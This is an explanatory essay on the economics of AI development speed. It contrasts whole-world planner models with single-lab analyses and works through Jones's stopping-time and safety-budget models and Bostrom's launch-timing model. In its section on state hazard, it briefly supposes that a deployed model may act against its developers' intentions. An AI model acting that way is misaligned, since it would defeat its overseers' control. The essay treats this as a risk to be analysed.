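# When whole-world models of AI development should give way to analysis for a single decision maker

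## Two ways to analyse AI development: for the whole world and for one actor

A few companies, called frontier labs, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that support them, which some labs own and others rent from compute providers. Many researchers and some lab leaders expect very capable AI to bring large gains in health and income. Many of them also fear a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Economists and philosophers, as well as engineers, therefore now ask how fast development should go and whether it should pause at some point.

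Analysts sometimes work out which course of AI development would be best, as if a single decision maker could set it for everyone. At other times they start from a particular lab, regulator or compute provider and work out how it should use its limited powers while everyone else makes their own choices. Two analysts who agree on the facts and on what matters can give opposite advice if they take these different approaches.

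### Planner models and actor analyses

A planner model finds the course of AI development with the highest welfare, as if one decision maker controlled it all. It has a welfare function that scores each possible outcome, a choice variable that the planner sets, and constraints that the planner cannot change. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), technology determines A, the most that people could consume at a given date. The planner picks a fraction x between 0 and 1, and people consume C = A·x. A lower x means less consumption and less danger, and can represent a ban on a risky production method or spending on pandemic detection. The planner cannot change how A grows, and chooses the path of x that yields the most welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. Nobody in the model evades the ban or moves production abroad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*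 (2026), Bostrom has the planner choose a launch date for AI far more capable than people, though he concedes that nobody actually controls that date.

An actor analysis works out what one named decision maker should do, given its options, information and aims, and the likely responses of others. Much of this comes from decision analysis, a discipline that developed around Ron Howard at Stanford. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, credits him with coining the term. Decision analysts call a decision good if it fits what the decision maker wanted, could do and knew at the time, even if bad luck leads to a bad outcome. A frontier lab, for example, can choose how much compute to use for research and when to release a model, but not how fast its rivals go. It knows the results of its own safety tests but very little about theirs. Accounting for the responses of others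 requires game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another.

### Whose welfare, and whose options

Discussions of AI policy often confuse two questions: whose welfare counts, and whose options the analyst is comparing. Economists have confused them too. Orthodox tax theorists wrote as if they were advising a benevolent despot, and the public choice school, much of it building on James Buchanan's work, objected. According to Econlib, the school wanted a formal model of the political process in which people have the same motives as ordinary taxpayers. Modelling the political process changes the assumption about what options the despot has, while assuming ordinary motives changes the one about his aims. An analyst can keep or drop each assumption independently, which gives four combinations.

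| | Options: everyone's choices at once | Options: one actor's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: the welfare of the whole world** | A planner sets the speed of all AI development for everyone's benefit | A lab cares about everyone but controls only itself |
| **Aim: the interest of one actor or group** | All the labs agree on the speed that earns them the most jointly | A lab picks the speed that earns it the most |

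Planner models occupy the top left cell, and both cells on the right call for an actor analysis. The bottom left cell is easy to overlook. An example is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which Gan (2026) computes the research speed that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. Gan points out that this speed is not the best for society, because the joint payoff leaves out customers' gains and outsiders' losses. Even a planner with complete control must decide whose welfare to count. In Bostrom's analysis, for example, the old and the sick benefit more from an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

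The top right cell causes the most confusion. A lab that works for the benefit of humanity shares the planner's aims but has fewer options, so its best choice may not be a smaller version of the planner's. If a lab says it works for the benefit of humanity, outsiders therefore cannot conclude that it cares only about money just because it presses ahead. But a lab that does care only about money can make the same argument, which is a good reason to ask for the numbers behind it.

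### An invented example

Suppose that three labs are developing very capable AI and that, if they all continue at their present speed, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. (All figures in this example are invented.) If all three labs wait a year and spend it on safety research, the risk falls to 14 percent. But cures and other benefits also arrive a year late, which we assume is as bad as 2 percentage points of risk. The 6-point fall in risk outweighs this loss by 4 points, so a planner who controlled all three labs would make them wait.

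Now suppose that only the most careful lab can be counted on to wait. Its delay removes 1 point of risk, but a less careful rival takes the lead and adds 1.5 points. The benefits of AI still arrive on time because the rivals keep to their schedule, so there is no loss from delay to subtract. Waiting therefore produces a net loss of 0.5 points. The careful lab should not wait, even though the planner, who has the same values and believes the same facts, should.

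In this example, the careful lab most needs to know the probability p that both rivals would follow if it waited. With probability p the world gains 4 points, and otherwise it loses 0.5, so waiting is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 0.5 × (1 − p), that is, when p exceeds one in nine. A planner model leaves out p because it assumes that the labs will comply.

### Externality and the second best

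An externality is an effect of an action that falls on other people, so the person acting ignores it, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Gan uses the term hazard externality for the part of the danger from one AI lab's speed that falls on others. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab had at stake. With three identical labs, each therefore counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of being faster. A rule that made the three labs count all their joint losses would still leave out the losses of everyone who owns no part of a lab.

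Externalities help explain why profit-seeking labs go faster than is good for them as a group, but not why the careful lab in the example, which already counts every harm to every person, still cannot get the 4 points by waiting. The theory of second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, applies to that lab. They showed, roughly, that when one condition of the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

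Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, stresses that the mathematics of second best applies to optimisation in general, not only to markets. An objective F depends on variables x₁ to xₙ, and a constraint G = 0 limits which values they can take together. At the best point, the rate at which any two variables trade off in the objective equals the rate at which the constraint lets one replace the other, so Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i, where the subscripts mark partial derivatives. Lipsey and Lancaster added a further constraint that breaks one of these equalities, for instance F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1, and solved the problem again. At the new best point, the other equalities in general fail too, even though nothing prevents the planner from satisfying them.

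*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) reprints an economic illustration by Lancaster. An economy has a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody can change, and another monopoly whose price the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price would equal the cost of making one more unit. In Lancaster's example, however, the best regulated price is above that cost. The monopoly that nobody can change already charges too much, so people buy too little from it, and setting the regulated price at cost would draw away still more of its customers.

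The theorem is a negative result, which limits what it proves about AI. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, restates it as a warning against using the conditions of the ideal as guides to piecemeal policy. He rejects the common reading that officials should do nothing until they have worked out the best achievable state of the whole economy. The theorem therefore implies only that the planner's preference for restraint by every lab is no evidence that restraint by one lab does good; it does not imply that one lab's restraint does harm. Wiens adds that the best adjustment to some obstacles is just what one would expect. The three-lab example shares the theorem's logic but is not an instance of it, because the proof needs variables that can change by small amounts, and the labs in the example either wait or do not. Either way, a lab needs specific knowledge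 of how its rivals would react.

Lipsey also argues for leaving things as they are when such knowledge is missing altogether. If welfare rises to a peak and falls on both sides, a small step in the wrong direction loses more than a step of the same size in the right direction gains. An official with no idea which direction is right should therefore expect a change to reduce welfare. This argument applies poorly to AI, because the status quo is rapid development, and a lab that changes none of its plans will still face a new level of danger next year.

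### Hazard, and two ways for it to build up

The 20 percent in the example is a probability for a whole period. Modellers usually work with hazard instead, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards can simply be added together, across months or across labs, and probabilities cannot: two successive periods with a 50 percent risk each make a total risk of 75 percent. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the conversion. If H is the cumulative hazard, the sum over the period, then the probability of catastrophe is

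P = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. At low levels the two numbers almost coincide, and then they part: a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and halving that H brings the probability down only to 50 percent. In the three-lab example, going from 20 to 14 percent means cutting H from 0.22 to 0.15, or by about a third.

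Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same formula to an unlimited future. Civilisation has some chance of lasting forever only if H stays finite, so the yearly hazard must eventually fall towards zero, because even a small hazard that never shrinks would end civilisation at some point.

Danger can accrue in two ways. State hazard accrues with the time spent at a capability level: a deployed model may act against its developers' intentions, and each month of use gives it another chance. Step hazard accrues with each advance to a higher level, since nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates the state kind with asteroid strikes, and treats the creation of the first superintelligence as one single step. Gan spreads the step over the whole climb and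 puts the two together as

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

Here λ is the hazard at a given moment, F is the level of capability, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. State hazard is h(F), k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both h(F) and k(F).

Suppose that development slows to half its speed. The world spends twice as many months at each level, so total state hazard doubles. Total step hazard stays the same, because the world still moves through the same levels. Without any progress on safety, slowing down would therefore add danger. It reduces the total hazard only if the extra months raise S by enough. Most disputes about delay therefore depend on safety productivity, which is how far a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. A full pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use continue to generate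 state hazard.

By the same reasoning, speeding up can be safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state hazard, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. The case is less clear in their treatment of step hazard, where each new technology carries a fixed danger of its own. Faster progress then only brings the same dangers forward, and stopping for good would avoid the later ones. *Existential Risk and Growth*, as revised a year later (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But this growth speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn in the earlier version that advancing some technologies ahead of others can have quite different effects, so the result is weak support for speeding up AI in particular.

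A single lab also has less control over these dangers than a planner does. A planner can prevent the hazard of a step by cancelling it, but if a lab declines the step and a rival takes it a month later, the lab has just delayed the hazard, which helps only if the month was useful. Likewise, if a lab withdraws one of its models from use, the state hazard from comparable models at other companies remains.

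### The first-glance case for each, and how to test it

The planner model seems the natural tool for a danger that would fall on everyone. An analyst has to consider all three labs together to find the 4 points that the world could gain, and so what a treaty or a law would be worth. Three separate actor analyses could all be correct and still leave the risk at 20 percent, without anyone having looked at the better possibility. Governments can sometimes impose a common rule that limits every developer at once, and the legislators who draft it have to know what speed to aim for.

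However, no reader of a planner model has the planner's powers. A lab's board chooses among the lab's own options, and by Gan's calculations one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Analysing a single actor's decision can also take less work. To compare two release dates, the board needs to estimate how their effects differ, and can leave open many questions about the value of the long-run future that a planner has to answer. It also needs to forecast what competitors will do, which may be just as hard as answering those questions.

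Three criteria help to decide between these claims in particular cases. The first is *tractability*, which is whether the analysis can be completed with existing data and methods. Getting the inputs is normally harder than solving the equations. Signs of tractability are measured inputs, a calculation that other people have rerun, and a result that arrives before the decision is made. A calculation that depends mainly on a guess is less tractable. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and the paper's numerical scenario rests on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. Economics does little better when it tries to model a whole economy. Lipsey observes that nobody has built such a model with most of the features of real markets, such as firms that set their own prices and buyers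 who lack information. Analyses for a single actor must meet the same criterion, and a lab's estimate of how its rivals will react is often a guess too.

*Robustness* is whether the recommended action stays the same when uncertain assumptions change within a plausible range. If the best pause moves from five months to seven, for example, the advice is still to pause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case that clearly fails this test. In one of its scenarios, the danger of extinction builds up as AI makes the economy grow, and a planner decides whether to accept AI. The decision depends on relative risk aversion, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is above one, the planner tolerates very little risk, however fast the growth. At one or below, the planner tolerates far more, and faster growth raises the tolerance further. Economists routinely use values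 in both ranges. The careful lab's advice is fragile too, because the lab should have waited if the rival had added 0.9 points of risk instead of 1.5. Gan applies a demanding version of the test to regulation, counting a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

*Policy uptake* is documented use of an analysis in a law, a rule, a company policy or an official decision. Press coverage and ministers' praise do not count. A citation in the papers behind a regulation is decent evidence, but a record that the analysis changed a number or a choice is better, because officials sometimes add citations to a decision they have already made. Influence can also go unrecorded, for example when an adviser has read a paper and never mentions it. Uptake is separate from merit, since an agency may adopt a poor analysis and ignore a sound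 one. There is some reason to expect little uptake of planner models, because actual economic policy, as Lipsey describes it, pursues aims much more specific to the case at hand than the welfare of the whole community.

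## Jones's model of how long to run a risky AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones presents one of the simplest planner models of AI. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to a rate g, and that each year of running it carries a probability d of killing everyone. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run the AI before switching it off for good. Growth and danger then both stop, and consumption stays at the level it has reached. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

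In Jones's model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once rather than over time, so an answer of 40 years means 40 years' worth of each. This keeps the mathematics short enough to follow by hand.

### Deriving the stopping time

Jones counts death as zero and begins with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, a year of life is worth u + ln c, where u is its value today. After T years of growth, ln c equals gT. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−dT), so the planner maximises

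W = e^(−dT) · (u + gT).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. Running the AI for one more year adds g to the worth of every later year of life. It also puts the whole of that worth, u + gT, at risk with probability d. The planner should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal:

g = d·(u + gT), which gives T = 1/d − u/g.

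To find u, Jones starts with the $10 million value that American policymakers typically place on a life. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, this is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption, so u = 6. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and d at 1 percent. The formula then gives T = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over those 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three.

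If d is 2 percent, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so the planner should never start. The planner should run the AI only if d is below g/u, or about 1.7 percent. Jones calls his two values of d "completely made up" and says that the range of uncertainty surely includes both. The model therefore fails the test of robustness on its most important input. A planner who thought the two values equally likely would run the AI for about seven years, although neither value makes that the right plan. Growth matters as much: if AI raised it to only 6 percent, the planner should stop at once even if d were 1 percent.

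Oddly, logarithmic utility also leads the planner to accept more total risk when AI is safer per year. The cumulative hazard under the best plan is dT = 1 − du/g, which rises as d falls. When d is 0.1 percent, the best plan is to run the AI for 940 years, with a 61 percent chance of extinction. The planner accepts this much risk because, under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last.

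### How fast consumption loses its value

Economists usually let the curvature of utility vary. Curvature is the relative risk aversion that determined the scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and it equals one for logarithmic utility. When it is above one, welfare has an upper limit. With a curvature of 2 and today's value still at 6, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become.

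For any curvature, the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/d times a year's consumption, which is 10 times when d is 1 percent. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 only after the 55-fold rise in consumption. With a curvature of 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. That 57 percent rise takes 4.5 years with AI, at a 4 percent risk of extinction. For a curvature of 3, Jones gets 2.4 years and 2 percent. For 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as a central estimate, the same rule gives about 8 years and 8 percent. Curvature doesn't affect whether to start, which depends on whether the value of life today is below g/d. At d = 2 percent, g/d is 5 and the value is already 6, so the planner should not run the AI at all.

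There are decent reasons to set the 40-year answer aside. With a curvature of one or less, Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies that support a value above one. But these studies can only draw on choices over incomes people have had, and both papers apply them to societies far richer than any so far.

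The planner must also decide whose consumption to put into the formula. Jones uses the American average and points out that poorer people would take bigger gambles for higher living standards. At d = 2 percent and a curvature of 2, the average American should not run the AI at all, while someone with the same utility function and half the consumption would want to run it for about five years.

### When AI also saves lives

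AI might cure diseases as well as make people richer. Jones examines this in a second model, where the economy grows over time and the planner either adopts AI or does without it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the outset. The model yields a cutoff, the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and mortality either stays the same or falls by half.

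| Curvature | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, which on its own would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

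In Jones's model, halving mortality justifies far more extinction risk than infinite wealth does. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". Both determine how many years people get to live, so the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the benefit of lower mortality. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence relies on the same comparison of life expectancies.

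Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because the many future people who would live longer now count almost in full. Part of this increase comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore checks a world with a constant number of births and no discounting, where doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a 50 percent risk.

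These high cutoffs depend on the assumption that a planner who forgoes AI does so forever, leaving mortality at 1 percent. Waiting ten years to make AI safer would only delay cures by ten years, which is a much smaller loss. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once it no longer can. He also mentions that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. His planner treats the two as equal, and dropping this assumption could lower the cutoffs.

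### When standing still is dangerous too

The first model assumes that switching the AI off makes the world perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner single out this assumption in the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, from around the start of 2026. Their finding that some growth is usually safer than none depends on dropping the assumption.

Adding background danger to Jones's formula does not by itself change the answer. If a danger such as nuclear war carries a fixed yearly risk whether or not the planner runs AI, it reduces the value of the future by the same factor for every T, so the best T does not change. The advice reverses only if progress also removes danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it might, because faster development brings protective technologies sooner and makes people richer, and therefore willing to give up more for safety.

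The effect of wealth makes the hazard follow a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling as society grows richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the model, the planner gives up no consumption at first, because people are poor and extra consumption matters a great deal, and the hazard climbs with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption and the hazard declines. The outcome again depends on curvature. If it is above one, the hazard falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting for ever. Otherwise, a catastrophe is eventually certain.

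Speed has a small benefit in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own illustration. With a hazard today of 0.1 percent a year, growth of 2 percent and a curvature of 1.5, the chance of long-term survival is 65 percent. A sudden leap that brings ten years of progress at once raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Jones's AI would bring ten years' worth of progress in two, since two years of growth at 10 percent equal ten at 2 percent. Reaching the same technology level sooner would cut the cumulative background hazard from about 0.011 to 0.002, a reduction of 0.009. But if d, the annual extinction risk from running the AI, is 1 percent, two years of running it add 0.02. On these figures, AI raises the total risk of extinction, and it would lower it only if d were below roughly 0.44 percent a year. Whether faster progress is safer therefore depends on how the risk from AI itself compares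 with the background risk that progress removes.

Their result also requires safety policy to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then make catastrophe certain in a world that might otherwise have survived. This is a serious limitation for AI, where one of the main worries is that capabilities will advance faster than safety research. They also state that the paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

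These qualifications are easy to overlook. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, concludes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper that companies should accelerate through uncertainty, because risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This applies a result about the whole world's technology to a single firm's product launches. Yet the commentary also quotes their statement that faster growth makes the danger from new experiments worse if that danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation.

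### From a stopping time to a budget

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and calculates how much of their income people should give up to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to forgo nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced activity. He concedes that few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount. The stronger argument is that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

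In the model, extinction can occur only once, at the end of a ten-year period. Spending reduces the risk, with diminishing returns, but can never remove all of it. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The curvature of utility is 2, and future generations are given no weight. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

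Jones changes one assumption at a time, and the best safety budget ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, when only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 percent, when people care about a single future generation as large as the present one. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best budget falls to 7.2 percent because each dollar removes less risk. If it would eliminate 80 percent, the budget also falls, to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed. A government that learns safety research works better than it thought may therefore need to spend either more or less.

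A simple calculation gives an approximate test for when to spend nothing on safety. In the baseline, the removable risk is 0.5 percent and each life at stake is worth about 120 years' consumption, so removing all of that risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by the share of the risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) and by the number of years (10) gives 3. The best budget is zero if the product is below 1, as it would be if the initial risk were 0.1 percent or if safety work were a fifth as effective.

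Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk varied evenly between 0 and 2 percent, the removable share between none and all, and the period between 5 and 20 years. Effectiveness and the value of life varied too. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When the initial risk could go as high as 10 percent, the average budget rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the budget was zero in 13 percent of the simulations.

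The simulations show how the answer varies across ranges that Jones chose himself, so the 65 percent doesn't measure how likely spending is to be justified. Nobody has yet measured how productive safety spending is, and the even spread between useless and highly effective spending mostly reflects that ignorance. Still, the advice to spend on safety is more robust than the stopping time. Because returns diminish, any budget up to the best one is better than nothing. Spending 1 percent of GDP therefore beats spending nothing in at least 65 percent of the simulations, and in the others it wastes at most 1 percent of GDP, about $850 per American per year. A wrong stopping time could mean accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for nothing, or giving up most of the benefits of AI.

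### Who could use the answer

Nobody sets T, but governments set budgets every year and can revise them as evidence comes in. The budget calculation also resembles work officials already do: American agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they write safety rules, and for years they priced carbon emissions using the social cost of carbon, which also came from planner models. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. They consider it a better guide for democracies than longtermism, the view that people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, because following longtermist arguments can require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

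Jones's budget is still the one a planner would choose for everyone. Each person in the model cares only about their own life, but everyone spends the same amount, and the total determines the risk. A national government controls only its own citizens' spending. Suppose Jones's figure for the effectiveness of safety spending applies to shares of world GDP, and a country with a quarter of that GDP acts alone and considers only its own people. Each percent of its income then buys a quarter as much safety as when everyone contributes. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best budget in Jones's equation drops from 15.8 percent of the country's GDP to about 1.5 percent, and a country with a fifth of world GDP should spend nothing. The calculation changes again if other countries also contribute, because they will already have bought some of the most useful safety work.

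A finance ministry therefore needs to know, besides the headline figure, what its money would buy given what others spend, and whether companies would cut their own safety work in response. Jones ends by pointing out that AI labs impose huge externalities on everyone else. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but leaves the question open. Answering it would require an actor analysis of how labs and chip buyers would respond to the tax.

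Officials have noticed this work, but no law, rule, budget or other official decision is known to rely on either of Jones's papers, though a citation in an agency's working documents could easily go unnoticed. The most prominent official mention is the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a university lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government. Leigh cites both of Jones's papers, as well as Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and repeats the budget figures of 1 percent and more than 8 percent of GDP. (He attributes the 8 percent to the baseline, but it is the average of the simulations.) He says he is not advocating any single policy, and he proposes no sum for Australia to spend. He does recommend that governments ask how every frontier technology affects the hazard rate, and that a country of Australia's size specialise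 in one area of safety, such as biosecurity or the evaluation of AI models.

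## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, whereas Jones's planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI. In Bostrom's model, superintelligence either kills everyone at its launch or cures ageing and most diseases. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient who needs dangerous surgery and could postpone it in the hope of a better surgeon.

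The planner in this model counts only people who are already alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later if humanity survives. Bostrom planned a second analysis from the impersonal view but left it out because the paper was already long.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a planner who must launch today or never. Let m₀ be an average person's yearly hazard of death today, m₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. If a hazard stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that hazard. Never launching therefore gives each person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching with a risk x of extinction gives (1 − x)·q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

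x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀).

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years today and 1,400 years after a successful launch, because he assumes that everyone would then keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If life gets longer but no better, the planner should accept any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the cutoff is 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

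These cutoffs are so high partly for the same reason as Jones's: the only alternative is to do without AI forever.

### How long to wait

In the next version, safety research lowers the risk P at a continuous rate k. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to k = 0.105, and a fall of 50 percent to k = 0.693. Suppose that the planner considers waiting slightly longer. A successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years to each person. Per year of delay, people lose m₀(1 − P)/m₁, because some of them die before a launch that would probably have saved them. They gain kP/m₁ from the lower risk, plus the year they live in the meantime. The planner should launch when the loss equals the gain:

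m₀(1 − P) = kP + m₁, which gives P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix, but solves it for the launch date. If the risk starts at p₀, the wait is (1/k)·ln(p₀/P), or zero if p₀ is already below P.

Take a starting risk of 50 percent. If it falls by 1 percent a year, the threshold P is 69 percent, so the planner should launch at once and accept an even chance of extinction. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent. At 50 percent a year, the wait is 3.9 years and the remaining risk 3 percent. All three waits match the table in the paper. (The table has one misprint, which a reader caught. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

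Faster safety research can therefore mean a longer or a shorter wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, the planner should not wait, because the deaths during the delay would outweigh the small gain in safety. The longest wait, 9.6 years, comes when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year. At faster rates the wait shrinks again, because research makes the launch safe enough sooner.

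The planner can only guess k. The life expectancies below, in years, show the effect of a wrong guess. They come from applying Bostrom's formula to each combination of wait and rate, again with a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Actual yearly fall in risk | Launch now | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 9.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 663 | 612 |
| 10% | 700 | 852 | 910 |
| 50% | 700 | 1,231 | 1,115 |

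The ideal launch date is sensitive to k, but waiting about four years is a decent choice at all three rates. Waiting that long lowers life expectancy by 37 years if safety research turns out to be nearly useless, and raises it by at least 150 years at the other two rates. A planner who is unsure about k therefore has good reason to wait a few years, even though launching today is best at one of the three rates.

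Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) is an earlier model with the same structure. Binder's planner cares only whether humanity survives, so the only harm from waiting is the yearly chance λ that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, ends humanity first. The planner should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to λ/(λ + k), where k is the yearly rate at which that risk falls. If λ is 0.1 percent and k is 10 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, Binder's planner waits 38 years, compared with 9.4 for Bostrom's. Nearly all of the difference arises because Bostrom's model counts individual deaths, at 2.5 percent a year, as the harm from delay.

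Binder also considers a single actor's choice. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher λ than humanity does, so it will accept a higher risk when it launches. If it puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1 percent, its threshold is almost 9 percent. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12 percent to 6 percent, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1 percent.

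### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time: the planner discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, life after the launch is twice as good, and people are mildly averse to gambling with their lifespans. The waits below are for a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Length of life only | With discounting | With better life too | With risk aversion too |
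|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

The advice holds under all these changes when safety research is productive, but ranges from launching today to waiting a generation when research is slow. Discounting has such a large effect because it greatly reduces the value of a longer life. At 3 percent a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only 33 years today, and a 40-year life is worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

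The figure of 1,400 years matters less than one might expect. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, objected that it was arbitrary and that a life of a million years would make the planner launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that even a billion years would not have this effect in his fuller models. The planner also still waits in the simple timing model. As m₁ approaches zero, the threshold rises only to m₀/(k + m₀), which shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1.

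### A short pause at the end

In the model so far, the planner can launch superintelligence at any time, but nobody can build it yet. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI). He does not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely.

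Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. After the first 1.3 years, the risk is 48 percent lower than when AGI arrived. At the 5 percent rate, the remaining risk falls by only 23 percent over the following five years.

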